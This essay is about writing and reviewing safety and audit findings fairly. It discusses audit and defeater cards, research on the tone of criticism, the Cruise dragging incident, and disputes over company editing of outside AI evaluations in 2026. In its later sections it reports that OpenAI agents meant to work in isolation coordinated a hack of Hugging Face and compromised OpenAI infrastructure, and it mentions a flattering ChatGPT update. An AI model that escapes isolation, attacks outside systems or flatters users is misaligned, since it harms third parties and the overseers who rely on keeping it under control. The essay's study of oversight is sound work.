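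Feedback that contained praise had an average effect of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for feedback without it, perhaps because praise also makes people think about themselves. These figures measure task performance, not willingness to admit a mistake, but they give a critic reason to write about the checker rather than Halloran's talents.

### Templates for AI findings

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report the context of an AI audit. An audit card records who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also covers assumptions, limitations and the conditions that would make the result out of date. If Halloran had filled in a card in March, it might have included the words "generic drug names only".

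The card covers information that audit reports often leave out. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the auditors tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. The card draws on 25 earlier works and interviews with 10 experts. The interviews helped refine it but did not test whether people judge an audit more accurately when they have the card.

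A second template records objections. In safety engineering, a *defeater* is anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that "can safely fly in current wind conditions", unless it meets unexpected turbulence higher up. A card for the prescription checker might begin, "It catches known dangerous pairs, unless the pharmacist types a brand name."

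Each card records who raised the objection and how, which version and part of the system it concerns, how serious it is, what anyone has done about it, what risk remains, and any replies or reasons for dismissing it. That could help the reviewer who dismisses three hospital reports one at a time and forgets each one, because the first two would still be in the file when the third arrived.

Gohar and colleagues derived 16 criteria for the cards from 46 papers and tried them out in two case studies of physical systems controlled by software, but left user studies to future work. A busy reviewer might fill in every box without thinking about the objection, or feel that writing it down has dealt with it.

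In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend countering the developer's blind spots with critics inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. They also propose showing executives the level of confidence visually where possible, since the people who decide whether to stop using a system may have little technical background. Nyhan and Reifler's graphs offer some indirect support for this, but voters looking at temperatures are in a very different situation from executives looking at a safety case.

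A diagram can also mislead. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. A diagram of seven green boxes, each marked 95%, might reassure an executive, although the chance that all seven hold would be only about 70% (0.95⁷) if they are independent.

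An older proposal would change only the name of the safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that people involved in the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and he recommended calling such documents *risk cases*. The idea is plausible, because people asked to write a risk case should look for risks. But as with the cards and the diagrams, there seems to be no trial showing that the new name leads reviewers to judge a finding more fairly.

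### One finding, written twice

Suppose a hospital tests version 1 of the prescription checker in October and sends the result to Halloran. The figures are invented. Here is the finding as an accusation:

> Halloran's approval of this checker was a disgrace. Pharmacists type brand names all day, and any competent reviewer would have tested them. Halloran didn't bother, presumably to keep the client happy. We found that the checker missed 30 of 200 dangerous pairs. Patients have been in danger since March because of Halloran's negligence.

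And here it is as a report:

> In March, Halloran stated that version 1 misses no more than 1 dangerous drug pair in 200 when pharmacists use it for adults. We have since entered 200 dangerous pairs into version 1, using a brand name for one drug in each pair, and it missed 30. When we entered the same pairs by generic name, it caught them all. About one entry in five contains a brand name, so we estimate that version 1 misses about 3 pairs in 100 in normal use, six times the stated limit. The user guide already said in March that pharmacists could enter brand names, but the March test used only generic names, and nobody had yet reported a failure. We ask you to decide by Friday whether to suspend the approval. Until then, we recommend telling pharmacies to enter generic names.

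The closest evidence on tone comes from the psychologist Robert Baron (1988). In his first experiment, students received either considerate, specific criticism of their work or harsh criticism that blamed their personal failings. Harsh criticism made students angrier and more tense, and they said they would be more likely to resist or avoid the critic in a future disagreement and less likely to collaborate.

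| What the report does differently | Closest evidence | How far it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out Halloran's character and motives | Baron on harsh criticism; Kluger and DeNisi on threats to self-esteem | Fairly close, but neither studied people withdrawing an approval |
| Puts the March limit next to the October result | Hsee; Toma and Bell | Indirect, because people were judging value and not safety |
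| States what was knowable in March | None | Untested |
| Asks for a specific decision by a date | The Cochrane review on action plans | Indirect, and nobody has tested the deadline |
| Uses four labelled parts | None | Untested |

The report also differs from the accusation in substance, because it contains more evidence. The hospital entered the same drug pairs under generic names and showed that the brand names were the problem, rather than an unusually hard set of drugs. A fair experiment on wording would have to give both groups of readers that result.

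The part about what was knowable lets Halloran admit the fault without admitting that every decision in March was careless, but it also includes an awkward detail, the user guide. If Halloran starts arguing about the guide, the decision about patients may be delayed. The hospital could avoid this by asking for the suspension first and sending its account of March later. American financial auditors face the same temptation to assign blame, and AS 2905 calls for factual disclosure without comment on anyone's motives.

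An accusation may still work on other readers. A journalist or regulator might notice it and ignore a more considerate version. Users mocked the flattering ChatGPT update, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, though it helped that anyone could reproduce the fault.

To test whether one way of writing a finding is better than another, researchers could send reviewers sound and unsound findings in versions that differ in one feature at a time, then measure understanding, belief and action separately. Suppose reviewers accept 60% of sound findings and 10% of unsound ones in an ordinary format, but 80% and 30% in a more persuasive format. If 25 of every 100 findings are sound, the persuasive format leads to five more correct acceptances and 15 more mistaken ones per 100 findings. That may be worthwhile if ignoring a dangerous fault is much worse than suspending a system needlessly, but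 it would not make the format fairer.

### When softer wording hides the finding

A writer can state a fault bluntly and still be polite about the reviewer. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,000 people and found no evidence that correcting a false belief makes people hold it more strongly (*The Elusive Backfire Effect*, 2019). Writers therefore have little reason to be vague about the facts to protect the reader's feelings.

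Presenting evidence without comment can also hide a finding, as regulators of the driverless taxi company Cruise discovered in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise showed regulators video of the crash the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, employees at the meetings knew about the dragging but intended to rely on the video to show it. Poor internet connections probably kept some regulators from seeing the whole video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging.

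California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued Cruise's driverless permits, said the video its staff saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise disputed this. The department received the longer footage on 13 October and suspended the permits 11 days later. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But in 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation.

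Whatever Cruise's staff intended at the meetings, a single sentence saying that the car had dragged the woman after stopping would have been understood even over a bad connection. The department reversed its own approval fairly quickly once it had the footage, so on 3 October it probably didn't understand what had happened, rather than being unwilling to change its decision.

The AI reports of 2026 raise a subtler problem, because companies now comment on what outsiders write about them. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. The three spent six days at OpenAI. Their August report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents'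 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives an unusually frank account of how it was edited.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. After OpenAI gave feedback, the investigators also corrected the report and edited its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They explain in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These concerns affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

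Some of OpenAI's involvement clearly improved the work. After the investigators noted in their second private draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set of transcripts. The published report also states plainly that about 700 agents took part in the attack. But readers can't compare the report with the drafts, so they can't tell what effect the changes of emphasis had. Moving a fact from page 1 to page 60 of a 91-page report can keep most readers from noticing it, even if every sentence is still true.

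OpenAI also decided what the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR gives it as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned fixes were out of scope. However blunt its wording, the report could not show whether OpenAI's fixes were good enough, which someone deciding whether to let such agents run again would most want to know.

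The investigators' worry about future access is reasonable, because the public might learn less in the long run if one harsh report led companies to stop inviting investigators. But the same argument applies to every later report, and each time the company that benefits from a softer tone also decides whether to invite investigators again.

Removing evidence causes a different difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other AI developers.

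METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't judge the missing evidence, much of which METR considered open to several interpretations. In a letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

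White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with the report's conclusions, so the redactions do not seem to have been an attempt to suppress a conclusion it rejected. They mostly affect outsiders, who can understand the conclusion but must rely largely on METR's reputation to decide whether to believe it.

A companion report came closer to reversing an earlier judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but says METR thinks it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR worded this disagreement cautiously but put it in the opening sentence, where readers would easily see it.

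Anthropic's public wording was less informative than its private version, according to the commentator Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The company's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa writes, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If Brinsa's account is right, the public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5.

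The companies' control over such reports was under negotiation at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Another source said that evaluators may need information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk.

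Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off on reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI denied seeking a right to sign off on reports in full. It said that it mostly cuts confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose when the cuts are large. According to the sources, both companies still wanted strict control as late as 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

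Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the case for confidentiality, which is that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This reasoning justifies letting a company remove particular secrets, but it is a weaker argument for letting the company approve the whole report, because it could then delay an unwelcome conclusion without identifying any secret in it. New firms are also in the weakest position to object.

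Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. A veto right could still influence reviewers before they write the first draft, and a list of redactions would not reveal that.

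Evaluators could check whether editing has gone too far by giving the draft summary to one group of people unfamiliar with the case and the edited summary to another. Both groups would answer the same questions: what did the company claim, is it still true, and what does somebody now have to decide? If only the group that read the draft answers correctly, the evaluators should restore the sentence that was cut, even if the company prefers the new tone.
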